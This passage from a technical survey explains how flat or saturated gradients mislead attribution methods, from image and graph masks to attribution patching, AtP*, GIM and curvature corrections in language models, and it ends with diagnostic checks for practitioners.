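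Its successor, extremal perturbation, replaces the size penalty with a target area, as Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi describe in the *Supplementary Materials for "Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks"*. All mask entries start at 0.5. At each step the method sorts them and penalises their distance from a list in which the desired share, for example 20%, are ones and the rest are zeros. Fong and colleagues found that some of the earlier method's masks were speckled or entirely off the object, and suspect that the trade-off between the size and smoothness penalties was part of the cause.

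The target area creates a new risk in a flat region. If the model gives no gradient and the mask entries are equal, the way the software breaks ties when sorting them would determine which entries rise to 1. The mask would then have exactly the requested size but contain no information about the model.

*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) learns a single smooth outline instead of a value for each pixel. Its loss compares the network's embedding, or internal representation, of the original image with those of two edited versions, one that keeps the outlined region and one that blurs it. The loss does not use class probabilities, so it avoids the flat ends of softmax. But the mask changes only near the outline, so the outline gets little signal if the model does not respond to the pixels there.

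In one illustration, nine outlines that started at different places in an image all ended on the same object. Karimzadeh and colleagues add that outlines starting closer to the important region converge faster and get stuck less often. On a standard ResNet-50 classifier, the method's faithfulness score was 0.050, against 0.091 for extremal perturbation. On DINO, a network trained without labels, the method scored 0.045, against −0.052 for extremal perturbation. With 100 images in each test, neither method is clearly better.

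Another family of methods trains a network to produce a mask for any image. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) found that losses that only rewarded deletion performed very poorly when the classifier stayed fixed. Combining a preservation loss with a deletion loss located objects best. They point out that a mask network can learn to exploit a fixed classifier's quirks, so flat gradients need not be the cause of the poor results.

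### Masks for time series

In *Beyond Sufficiency*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) name Dynamask and ExtrMask as typical mask methods for time series. Both start with a mask value of 0.5 for every feature at every time step. ExtrMask also learns the values that replace masked entries, using a second network that takes the series as input.

Learning the fill values does not by itself move the masked input out of a flat region. The derivative of the output with respect to a fill value is (1 − mᵢ) · ∂F(x̃)/∂x̃ᵢ, which contains the same model gradient. If that gradient is zero, only penalties train the second network. ExtrMask's original penalty pulls the fill values towards zero. This could help in the two-feature classifier, since lowering the fill value from 0.8 towards 0 moves the masked input to the steep part of the sigmoid. A later version of the deletion game instead pulls the fill values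 towards the original series, which would keep the masked input in the flat region around that series.

Repeated evidence in a series creates another kind of flatness. Ma and colleagues give the example of a heart recording with two patterns that usually occur together, either of which is enough to preserve a diagnosis of heart attack. While one pattern remains, masking the other may hardly change the output. A preservation mask can then keep either pattern, even if the model relies mainly on one of them. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that, for many images, a classifier can likewise reach a confident prediction in several separate ways.

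### GNNExplainer and the sign of the gradient

A graph neural network makes predictions about a graph, such as a molecule or a set of linked web pages, by passing information along its edges. GNNExplainer learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each edge, where 0 removes the edge and 1 keeps it. It chooses the weights by minimising the cross-entropy between the original prediction and the prediction on the weighted graph, plus penalties on the weights' size and entropy.

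*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He and Mishne, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the optimised mask depends only on the sign of each edge's gradient. The proof applies to a model with two classes and varies one edge weight at a time. The best weight is 1 if the predicted class's logit rises with the weight everywhere between 0 and 1, and 0 if the logit falls everywhere in that range. This is because the class's probability rises with its logit, so the cross-entropy falls as the logit rises.

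The theorem identifies the best weight but does not show that gradient descent will reach it. In the two-feature classifier with a fill value of 0.8, the logit also rises with each mask entry at every mask value. The best value for each entry without penalties is therefore 1, but after 500 steps of plain gradient descent the entries are still at 0.50002.

An irrelevant edge has a gradient of zero, so without penalties its weight would stay near its starting value. The size penalty pushes that weight to 0. Edges that count against the prediction also end up at 0, so a weight of 0 can mean either no influence or a negative influence. He and Mishne tell these apart by running GNNExplainer again with the opposite class as the target, which keeps the edges that count against the original prediction. If the model is very confident, this second run also starts from a steep loss, because it uses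 log(1 − p) instead of log p.

He and Mishne tested the theorem on graphs of 2,000 nodes, 10 of them red, 10 blue and the rest grey. A one-layer linear network predicted whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. They raised the learning rate to 0.5 to make sure GNNExplainer's weights converged, then compared those weights with a simple rule that gives an edge a weight of 1 if its gradient exceeds the size penalty of 0.001, and 0 otherwise. The average cosine similarity was 0.998.

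In a harder test, a four-layer network predicted how many steps separated a node from the nearest infected one. The similarity to the rule fell to 0.847, and even that is weaker evidence than it looks, because weights that never move can also score well. A constant mask has a cosine similarity of 0.87 to any rule that keeps three quarters of the edges. GNNExplainer ran for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.003. If each step moves θ by about the learning rate, as with Adam, a weight that starts at 0.5 can only reach a value between 0.43 and 0.57.

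In a flat model, the entropy penalty also makes the direction in which each weight moves depend on its random starting value. He and Mishne show that the penalty has no effect on average at the start, because the random weights average 0.5, and that it then speeds up whatever movement the first step began. Individual weights, however, start above or below that average. With the penalties from the infection test and a graph of 100 edges, their formula implies that weights starting above about 0.62 would rise towards 1 and all others would fall towards 0.

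The theorem's condition held for most edges in the node classification datasets, where only a small percentage of gradients changed sign as an edge's weight went from 1 to 0. In graph classification, almost all gradients did, so the gradient's sign at the original graph is not enough to predict the best weight.

### I-GOS

Qi and colleagues' I-GOS replaces the model's gradient in the mask update with an average of gradients, as in Integrated Gradients. It starts with a mask M of all ones and optimises it for the deletion game. At each step it scales M down towards zero in 20 stages, computes the gradient of the output at each stage, and averages the results. It then adds the ordinary gradients of the size and smoothness penalties. To choose the step length, it tries a long step and shortens it until the total loss falls enough.

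The average gradient can be large even when the gradient at the current mask is near zero. For the two-feature classifier with a fill value of 0, the plain gradient at M = (1, 1) is 0.00000004 per entry, while the average over 20 stages is 0.5. With a fill value of 0.8, the whole path is flat and the average is only about 0.000003. I-GOS, like IG, therefore needs a fill value that changes the prediction.

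Qi and colleagues designed their method to avoid local optima, not specifically to escape flat regions. They usually explain logits, so softmax is not the main obstacle. They also show that for a quadratic function with its minimum at the baseline, the averaged gradient is a constant multiple of the ordinary gradient, so it gives no better direction.

They tested I-GOS on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. These are the results for the VGG19 classifier with masks of 224 by 224 pixels:

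| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.0663 | 0.2551 |
| Ordinary mask optimisation | 0.0482 | 0.4158 |
| I-GOS | 0.0336 | 0.5246 |
| I-GOS with a fixed step length | 0.0393 | 0.5024 |
| I-GOS without added noise | 0.0559 | 0.4194 |
| I-GOS without the smoothness penalty | 0.0308 | 0.3712 |

The noise in the fifth row is random, and I-GOS adds it to the image at each stage to keep the mask from fitting small quirks of the classifier. Without it, I-GOS did worse than ordinary mask optimisation on deletion and barely better on insertion, so the averaged gradient alone does not explain the gain at this resolution. With coarser 28 by 28 masks, I-GOS beat ordinary optimisation on both tests even without the noise.

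The clearest evidence that the averaged gradient helps is the lower loss. At the coarser resolution, I-GOS reached a lower total loss than ordinary optimisation under all three penalty settings, for example 0.224 against 0.335. It was also faster on a ResNet-50, taking about 6 seconds per image instead of 17, because it took at most 15 steps instead of 500. However, the search for a step length may account for part of both gains.

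I-GOS usually works poorly when the classifier gives the class a probability below 0.01. The output may then be almost as low for the original image as for the blurred one, so the averaged gradient captures little change.

### StartGrad

StartGrad, introduced by Uendes and colleagues, changes only the mask's starting values. It ranks the features by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's probability at the unmasked input. It then spaces the ranks evenly between 0 and 1, so the feature with the largest absolute gradient starts at 1 and the one with the smallest starts at 0.

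StartGrad helped ShearletX most, a method that masks coefficients describing an image's edges at different scales and directions. Uendes and colleagues scored each mask by dividing the share of the class probability it retained by the share of the image information it retained. On 500 photographs classified by a ResNet18, ShearletX with StartGrad needed about 50 steps to match the median score it reached after 300 steps from an all-ones start. For WaveletX and a version of Fong and Vedaldi's method, StartGrad's early lead over the all-ones start was no longer statistically significant after 300 steps.

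They also tested ExtrMask on artificial series in which the feature that decides the label changes over time. The table shows how precisely the masks picked out the decisive values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Start | Preservation, 50 steps | Preservation, 500 steps | Deletion, 50 steps | Deletion, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 everywhere | 0.849 | 0.986 | 0.825 | 0.932 |
| All ones | 0.952 | 0.986 | 0.762 | 0.755 |
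| StartGrad | 0.922 | 0.987 | 0.869 | 0.948 |

In the preservation game, the starting values no longer mattered after 500 steps. In the deletion game, masks that started at all ones never caught up. One possible reason is that the gradient for the fill values contains the factor 1 − mᵢ, which is zero when every mask entry is 1, so the network that proposes the fill values learns nothing from the prediction at first. But on a second artificial dataset, the all-ones start nearly caught up, with 0.916 against 0.925 for StartGrad.

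Some kinds of flatness at the input affect StartGrad, but others do not. StartGrad ranks the gradients, which removes any factor they all share, so a nearly flat softmax does no harm as long as rounding leaves the gradients distinct. If rounding sets them all to zero, every feature ties and the starting mask contains no information. The mathematical argument for StartGrad does not help in that case, because it relies on the model being roughly linear between the original and the masked input. Under that assumption, a zero gradient implies the same result for every starting mask of the same size.

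If only some gradients are zero, StartGrad begins with false negatives, but the optimiser may correct them. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), the gradient is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, so the mask starts at (1, 0). With a fill value of 0, the masked input is also (1, 0). The second value is now the smaller one, so the output depends on it. The output's gradient with respect to m2 is 3, so the optimiser in a preservation game starts to raise m2 at once.

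Noise is harder to correct, because ranking spreads even meaningless differences across the full range from 0 to 1. Uendes and colleagues imitated uninformative gradients by shuffling them among the features before ranking them. On 250 photographs with WaveletX, starting masks from the shuffled gradients worked about as well as starting them from random values. When they reversed the ranking, so that the largest gradients got the lowest starting values, the masks did worse and did not recover during the optimisation.

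None of these tests examined saturated predictions separately, but the reversed ranking suggests that StartGrad could do badly on them. In Sundararajan and colleagues' photograph of a reflex camera, most of the pixels with high gradients lay outside the camera. StartGrad would begin by keeping those pixels and masking much of the camera. If the model's gradients were also flat on the masked images, the optimiser would have little gradient to correct the mask with.

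## Vanishing gradients at attention inside language models

Language models apply softmax in every attention layer as well as at the output, so gradients can also vanish in the middle of the network. This is a problem for researchers who use gradients to find which internal components produce a model's answer.

### Attention scores and attention weights

Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for every token and update these lists layer by layer. Attention copies information from one token's position to another's. Each layer contains several attention heads, which do this in parallel.

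For the position it is updating, a head computes a query. For every position it can read from, it computes a key and a value. The query, keys and values are all lists of numbers. The head then takes three steps:

1. It multiplies the query by each key (a dot product), which gives an attention score aⱼ for each position j.
2. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights sⱼ, which are positive and add up to 1.
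3. The head adds up the values, each multiplied by its attention weight.

The scores can be any real number, like logits. They decide where the head reads, and the values decide what it copies.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching is a form of ablation for internal components. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" and the same sentence with "Ashley gave a drink to". The researcher then reruns the first prompt, replacing one component's activation with its value from the second, and measures how much the output changes. Tanyel and Ayvaz note in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) that much of what researchers know about how language models work internally depends on such interventions.

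Every component needs its own run, which takes too much compute for large models. In AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one gradient:

estimated effect = (activation on the second prompt − activation on the first) · gradient at the first

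Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Apart from the sign, its formula is gradient times input with the second prompt's activation as the baseline, so it also returns near-zero scores when the gradients at the first prompt are near zero.

Researchers often use attribution patching to shortlist components, then measure those components with activation patching. Kramár and colleagues point out that the second step exposes false positives but not false negatives, because a component with a near-zero estimate is left off the shortlist and never measured.

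### Saturated attention weights

Attention saturates when one weight is close to 1. Suppose a head reads from two positions with weights 0.999 and 0.001, and a patch to the first key lowers that position's score by 10. The first weight falls to 0.043, a change of about −0.96. The gradient of a weight s with respect to its own score is s(1 − s), which is about 0.001 here, so attribution patching predicts a change of −0.01.

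With two positions, softmax is a sigmoid of the difference between the scores, so it flattens in the same way as the two-feature classifier. The gradient also underestimates changes in the other direction. Raising the second position's score by 10 increases its weight from 0.001 to 0.957, but the gradient predicts a rise of 0.01. Attribution patching can therefore miss when the head starts attending to a position, as well as when it stops.

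Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching's estimates with the true effects of patching each component in Pythia-12B, on a prompt about which country Barcelona is in. Many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys. Patching these often changed an attention weight substantially, as one would expect if saturation caused the errors.

### Attention self-repair

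An attention score's gradient can also vanish when no single weight is close to 1. If several positions carry the same information and one of them loses weight, softmax shifts that weight to the others, and the head's output hardly changes. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe this effect in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* and call it attention self-repair.

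To derive the gradient, let z be the model's output and gₖ = ∂z/∂sₖ the rate at which it responds to the weight of position k. Raising the score aⱼ raises its own weight at the rate sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) and changes every other weight at the rate −sⱼsₖ. By the chain rule,

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)gⱼ − Σ sⱼsₖgₖ, where the sum runs over every position except j.

Moving the term −sⱼ²gⱼ into the sum gives a simpler form:

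∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · (gⱼ − Σ sₖgₖ), where the sum now runs over all positions.

The model's output changes at some rate with each attention weight. The gradient for an attention score is its weight times the difference between that weight's rate and the weighted average of all the rates.

Now suppose the weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0), the values are (1, 1, 0), and z is the head's output, which is 1. The rates gₖ equal the values, and their weighted average is 1. The gradients for the first and second scores are both 0.5 · (1 − 1) = 0. The third gradient is also 0 because that score's weight is 0.

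Removing the first position leaves the output at 1 because its weight moves to the second. Removing both moves all the weight to the third, and the output falls to 0. Activation patching on one position at a time therefore does not detect the effect either. Neither position is a false negative on its own, since removing it alone changes nothing, but a researcher who discards both loses everything the output depends on.

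The formula also covers saturation. If one weight is close to 1, the weighted average nearly equals that position's own rate, so the difference between them is close to zero. In this case, though, a large enough patch to the single score does change the output, and activation patching detects the change.

Edin and colleagues searched for self-repair in seven models with up to 9 billion parameters. They looked at the most influential attention weights and counted a case when all positions with a weight above 0.01 had nearly equal rates. They found cases in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on thresholds they chose for convenience. Their ablations give more direct evidence, since removing the two largest scores together in these cases had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

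### AtP\*: recomputing the softmax

AtP\*, Kramár and colleagues' method, avoids the saturation problem by not taking a gradient through the softmax for queries and keys. It computes the attention weights that the patched query or key would produce, subtracts the original weights, and multiplies the differences by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. In the example with weights 0.999 and 0.001 and values 1 and 0, the estimated effect is −0.96. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

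AtP\* also addresses cases where a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is only 0.0025.

GradDrop addresses this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect reveals the direct effect of 1.00. In a model with 12 layers, the average would be about 0.09, which overestimates the total effect but is large enough for the component to be noticed.

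Kramár and colleagues measured how many forward passes a researcher needs to find and verify the most important components in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than methods that don't use gradients, such as patching random groups of components, and AtP\* needed fewer still. For attention components on the Barcelona prompt, most of AtP\*'s improvement came from recomputing the softmax.

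GradDrop corrected the three worst misses among the neurons. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times as large as the total effect, which fits the cancellation explanation. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have had another cause. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation varies from prompt to prompt. They recommend plain attribution patching for neurons in that case.

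They also propose a way to bound the effects that AtP\* still misses. The method patches random groups of components and compares the groups that contain a given component with those that don't. If effects roughly add up, this gives an upper confidence limit on the effect of any component outside the shortlist.

These tests measure how well components are ranked, not how accurately their effects are estimated. AtP\* also does not solve self-repair. For example, with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), removing the first score changes the weights by (−0.5, +0.5, 0), and multiplying by the rates (1, 1, 0) gives 0, which is the correct effect of removing that position alone.

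*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) avoids saturation differently, by applying IG to a single attention weight. The path starts with all scores at zero, where every position has the same weight, and ends at the actual scores. In the two-position example, the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.999 along this path, so the gradients are not all near zero. But the method only explains why a head attends to a position, not how much the model's output depends on that position.

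### GIM: a higher temperature in the backward pass

Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), tries to estimate the effect of changing several interacting components together. It leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass in three ways:

- It recomputes each attention softmax with a temperature of 2, which means dividing the scores by 2 first. This makes the weights more equal.
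- It treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant. Layer normalisation rescales a token's numbers to a standard size, so removing one component makes the others larger and partly hides the loss.
- It divides the gradient by 2 wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If a query is 4x and a key is 5x, their product at x = 3 is 180, but gradient times input gives 360.

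The higher temperature gives more weight to positions with different values, so the rates no longer cancel. With weights of 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001 and values of 1, 1 and 0, the higher temperature increases the first score's gradient about 21-fold, or 11-fold if the software also divides the gradient by the temperature.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which evaluates methods for finding circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that is enough to produce a certain behaviour. For circuits of different sizes, MIB keeps the highest-scoring connections, patches all the others, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains.

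The main measure, CPR, is the area under the resulting curve. It can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that favour the wrong answer. A second measure, CMD, is the average distance from the full model's behaviour, and it ignores the sign of the scores.

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching with IG | 1.56 | 0.07 |
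| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM leads by a wide margin on CPR but only matches IG on CMD. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful components from harmful ones, which does not improve its CMD score.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Matryoshka attribution* that CPR is flawed because it has no upper limit and depends mostly on large circuits. Even a random order of components scores about 0.25. Their method learns a mask by gradient descent. The mask changes many components at once and keeps a different number of them at each training step, so it can pick up joint effects that patching one component at a time misses. The method now leads MIB's official leaderboard with 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The leaderboard uses a secret test set, so these scores are not directly comparable with GIM's 2.13.

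It is also unclear how much of GIM's gain comes from repairing attention. Edin and colleagues removed each of the three changes in turn, in tests that scored input tokens instead of internal connections. Comprehensiveness is the average relative drop in the output as the highest-scoring tokens disappear, and sufficiency is the drop as the lowest-scoring ones disappear. Averaging their results over five models and six datasets gives:

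| Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the higher temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without constant layer normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without dividing by 2 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The higher temperature made little difference, although it is the only part that deals with attention self-repair. It may matter more for finding circuits, but these results are not evidence of that. The best temperature varied between models and datasets, and very high temperatures made the scores worse.

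### Correcting the estimate with curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct attribution patching with second derivatives. Let M(a) be the output as a function of one component's activation a, and let δ be the change that the patch makes to a. The true effect is M(a + δ) − M(a), and attribution patching estimates it as ∇M · δ. Their estimate adds the next term of the Taylor series:

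corrected effect = ∇M · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian of M, its matrix of second derivatives, at the original activation. The method gets the product Hδ without computing all of H, by taking the gradient of the number ∇M · δ. This takes one extra backward pass, and the whole procedure takes about three times as long as attribution patching.

The two terms also give a reliability score:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |∇M · δ|)

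This metric is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. Despite the metric's name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. A value near 1 means curvature could double the estimate or cancel it.

One attention head in GPT-2 helps the model detect repeated names. Its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest in the model, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score was (0.404 − 0.174)/0.174 = 1.32.

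For large patches, Zhang and Wang split δ into several equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each one. They tested the method on tasks that required the model to complete a sentence with the right name or recall a fact. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | IG, ten steps | GIM |
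|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow | 30.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow | 71.4 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |

With five steps, the correction removes most of the error on names in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but leaves most of it on facts and on names in Pythia-410M. The improvement looks larger when measured across all heads, including the many unimportant ones. In Gemma-2-2B, the median error fell from 7.4% to 0.8%.

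Some of the remaining error probably isn't caused by curvature. Integrated gradients here follows one head's activation from its original to its patched value, so by completeness its score should approach the head's exact effect as the number of steps grows. But for names in Pythia-410M, the error rose from 17.3% with 10 steps to 18.5% with 35.

### Whether local repairs are enough

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. For neurons, they found that the curvature of the model's output was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and that the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature gave errors above 750%. They class AtP\* and GIM as local repairs and conclude that such repairs are incomplete.

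Their comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a neuron's activation function f turns its input u into h = f(u). By the chain rule, the curvature of the output is

d²M/du² = M′(h) · f″(u) + M″(h) · f′(u)²

The local curvature f″ is multiplied by M′, the gradient of everything after the neuron, and M′ differs from neuron to neuron. Comparing d²M/du² with f″ alone omits M′, so the correlation could be low even if the second term were zero and all the curvature came from the neuron itself.

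Another of their results suggests instead that most of the error for neurons arises at the neuron's own activation function. In Pythia-410M, the typical error was 35.2% when they patched neurons before this function and 4.3% when they patched after it, although the rest of the network was the same. Kramár and colleagues patch neurons after the function for this reason.

The argument is stronger for attention heads. Zhang and Wang patched each head's output, which comes after the head's own softmax, so any nonlinear error must arise later in the network. AtP\* is incomplete because it recomputes the softmax only for patched queries and keys. If a patch to an early neuron affects a later head's keys, the neuron's gradient still passes through that head's softmax, which may be flat. GIM is harder to describe as local, because it changes every softmax in the backward pass.

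Zhang and Wang also compared the methods on head outputs in Pythia-410M. The typical error was 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP\*, 2.6% for GIM and 1.0% for their correction. The test included no queries or keys, so the comparison provides little evidence about AtP\* in its main use. They also wrote their own version of AtP\*, which they describe as making the softmax linear, whereas the original recomputes the softmax exactly.

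### Single effects and joint effects

The methods disagree partly because they estimate different things. AtP\* and the curvature correction estimate the effect of changing one component while the others are free to respond, whereas GIM estimates the effect of changing interacting components together. When a head has redundant information, these effects differ, so no single score can match both.

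The next table shows the results of each method on two small examples in which the head's output is 0.999. In the first, one position with weight 0.999 holds the information, and in the second, two positions each hold it, with a weight of 0.4995 apiece. In both, the remaining position has weight 0.001 and value 0. Each patch lowers one score by 10, and the last column gives the sum of each method's two separate estimates.

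| Method | One position holds it, and its score falls | Two positions hold it, and one score falls | Two positions hold it, and both scores fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual change | −0.96 | −0.001 | −0.96 |
| Attribution patching | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.01 |
| AtP\* | −0.96 | −0.001 | −0.002 |
| One-step curvature correction | −0.06 | −0.005 | −0.01 |
| Five-step curvature correction | −0.99 | −0.001 | −0.002 |
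| GIM's higher temperature | −0.30 | −0.11 | −0.21 |

AtP\* and the five-step correction are accurate for single patches but miss the joint effect. GIM captures more of the joint effect, but its estimate for a single redundant position is about 100 times too large. The GIM row leaves out constant factors, which don't affect the ranking of the scores.

Experiments on real models show a similar trade-off. Zhang and Wang found that GIM estimated the effects of the most important heads worse than plain attribution patching did on 12 of 13 tasks. On MIB, where many connections change at once, the order reverses. Both papers report CPR on the public test set, and their scores for attribution patching almost agree on these five tasks, so the other scores should be comparable too:

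| Model and task | Attribution patching | Five-step correction | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 1.19 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | 0.27 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 1.28 | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.97 | 2.52 |

The correction beats attribution patching on all five tasks, so better estimates for single components help to find circuits. But GIM does at least as well as the correction on every task, even though its estimates for single heads are poor.

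Edin and colleagues acknowledge that whether to measure single or joint effects depends on the causal question. A researcher who wants to edit one head needs the effect of that head alone, but finding everything that supports an answer requires joint effects, because a backup component may have no effect until the main one is gone. GIM assumes that a change always reaches all interacting attention scores together, an assumption Edin and colleagues call naive.

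### Where the curvature correction fails

The theory behind the correction relies on the Hessian changing slowly between the original and the patched activation. If the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance, the remaining error is at most L · |δ|³/6, where |δ| is the size of the patch. Splitting the patch into K steps divides this bound by K².

The cubed distance makes large patches risky. For names in Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error, from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps reduced it to 18.0%. For the saturated attention weight, the one-step correction is too small. Softmax is smooth, but a change of 10 in the score is so large that the curvature at the starting point recovers only −0.06 of −0.96. The reliability score of about 5 still indicates that the original estimate is wrong, even though the one-step correction cannot fix it.

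Zhang and Wang estimated L from the Hessian at three points along each patch. The resulting error limit held in 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Most violations in GPT-2 were in the first layer, where the Hessian changed much faster than in the middle of the network. A violation doesn't prove the assumption is false, because an estimate of L from three points can be too low.

The reliability score divides by the original estimate, so it is undefined when that estimate is exactly zero. Zhang and Wang treat such components as unreliable and correct them, but the correction is also zero if the model is completely flat at the starting point. HETA's curvature term is likewise zero in a flat region of a ReLU network. Units with sharp thresholds cause a similar problem, because their slope and curvature do not show how far away the threshold is.

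Exact measurements avoid this dependence on derivatives. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a small sample of components, take the median error of attribution patching on that sample, and add it to the estimates for the components they did not measure. They use the remaining computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates.

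Applying the same correction to every component cannot identify an important one among many with near-zero estimates, and neither can measuring only the components with the largest estimates. Errors measured on other prompts can help, because attribution patching tends to make similar errors for the same component throughout a task. Zhang and colleagues measured these errors on some prompts and used them to correct estimates of each component's average effect on others. On factual recall, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79%. However, they still patched one component at a time, so their measurements also miss self-repair, and they caution that accurate single effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit.

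## How to tell a missing signal from a feature that does not matter

A near-zero score can result from a flat gradient, from cancellation, or from a feature that has no influence. The checks below help a developer find out which. They are listed in order of increasing compute, from one that needs only the scores to one that needs an extra run of the model for each feature or group of features.

### Raw scores before rescaling

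Plotting software usually divides each heatmap by its own largest values, so a map of tiny scores looks as strong as a map of large ones. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, adds up each pixel's scores over the colour channels and by default takes the absolute value of the sum. It then finds the value at which the scores up to and including it make up 98% of the map's total, divides every score by that value, and caps the results at 1.

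In the two-feature classifier, the plain gradient at (1, 1) is 0.00000004 for each feature, while integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature 0.5. After rescaling, both attribution maps are (1, 1).

Captum prints a warning if the threshold is below 0.00001, but this catches only extreme cases. With the baseline (0.7, 0.7), the probability rises by only 0.0003 along the path and IG gives each feature 0.00017, but no warning appears. A valid attribution map can also trigger the warning. If the 262,144 pixels of a 512 by 512 image shared a rise of 1 equally, each would score 0.000004.

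It helps to print the largest absolute score and the sum of absolute scores, both computed before adding up the channels. If the sum is far below the change in output that the user wants to explain, the gradient may be flat. Plotting several maps on the same colour scale also keeps a collapse in the scores visible. But small scores alone don't show whether the gradient is flat or the feature has no influence, and noise can make the scores large even when the output is flat.

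### Output and gradient along the path

The next step is to run the model at about 20 points between the baseline and the input and record the output and the size of the gradient at each. If the output stays nearly level and the gradient stays small, the path is flat. If the output is level but the gradient is large, either contributions cancel or the model is steep in directions off the path. In that case, Miglani and colleagues suggest comparing the scores with those from Left IG.

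The size of a gradient depends on the units of the features, so it can't be judged on its own. No single IG score can exceed the largest gradient on the path multiplied by the distance between baseline and input. In the two-feature classifier, this limit is 10 for the baseline (0, 0) but only 0.00005 for (0.8, 0.8), so no integration method can produce a large score on the second path.

The sampled gradients can miss a narrow jump that the outputs reveal, and neither curve says anything about inputs off the path.

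### The gap between the scores and the output

Integrated gradients (IG) scores should sum to the change in the model's output from the baseline to the input. Captum can return the difference between this sum and the output change as a "convergence delta". Captum's PyPI page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, recommends using more integration steps if the delta is large.

A small gap shows only that the scores add up correctly. If the baseline and the input give nearly the same output, D is near zero, and scores of zero satisfy completeness. The absolute gap is especially misleading in this case. The example on the package page has gaps of about 0.0000002 and 0.0000005, which look negligible. But with the baseline (0.8, 0.8), D is 0.000006, so a gap of 0.0000005 would be about 8% of it. A developer should compare the gap with D and check whether D is the change that needs explaining.

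The baseline also has to represent a meaningful absence of the component being scored. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) raises this problem for IG on attention weights. Scaling a single attention head to zero leaves the other heads active, so the reference output still contains their contributions, and the scores add up to a difference from a state that isn't neutral.

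### Another output, baseline or number of steps

Repeating the attribution with one setting changed at a time separates several causes:

- **Output.** If scores are near zero for the probability but large for the log-odds, the softmax or sigmoid caused the flatness. If they are near zero for both, the cause lies in the hidden layers or the choice of baseline, or the features have no influence.
- **Baseline.** If another baseline gives large scores, the first one probably shared a flat region with the input. The new scores explain a different comparison, so they don't prove the old ones wrong.
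- **Steps.** If ten times as many steps change the scores, the integration had not converged. If they change nothing, the scores may still be the exact result for a flat path.

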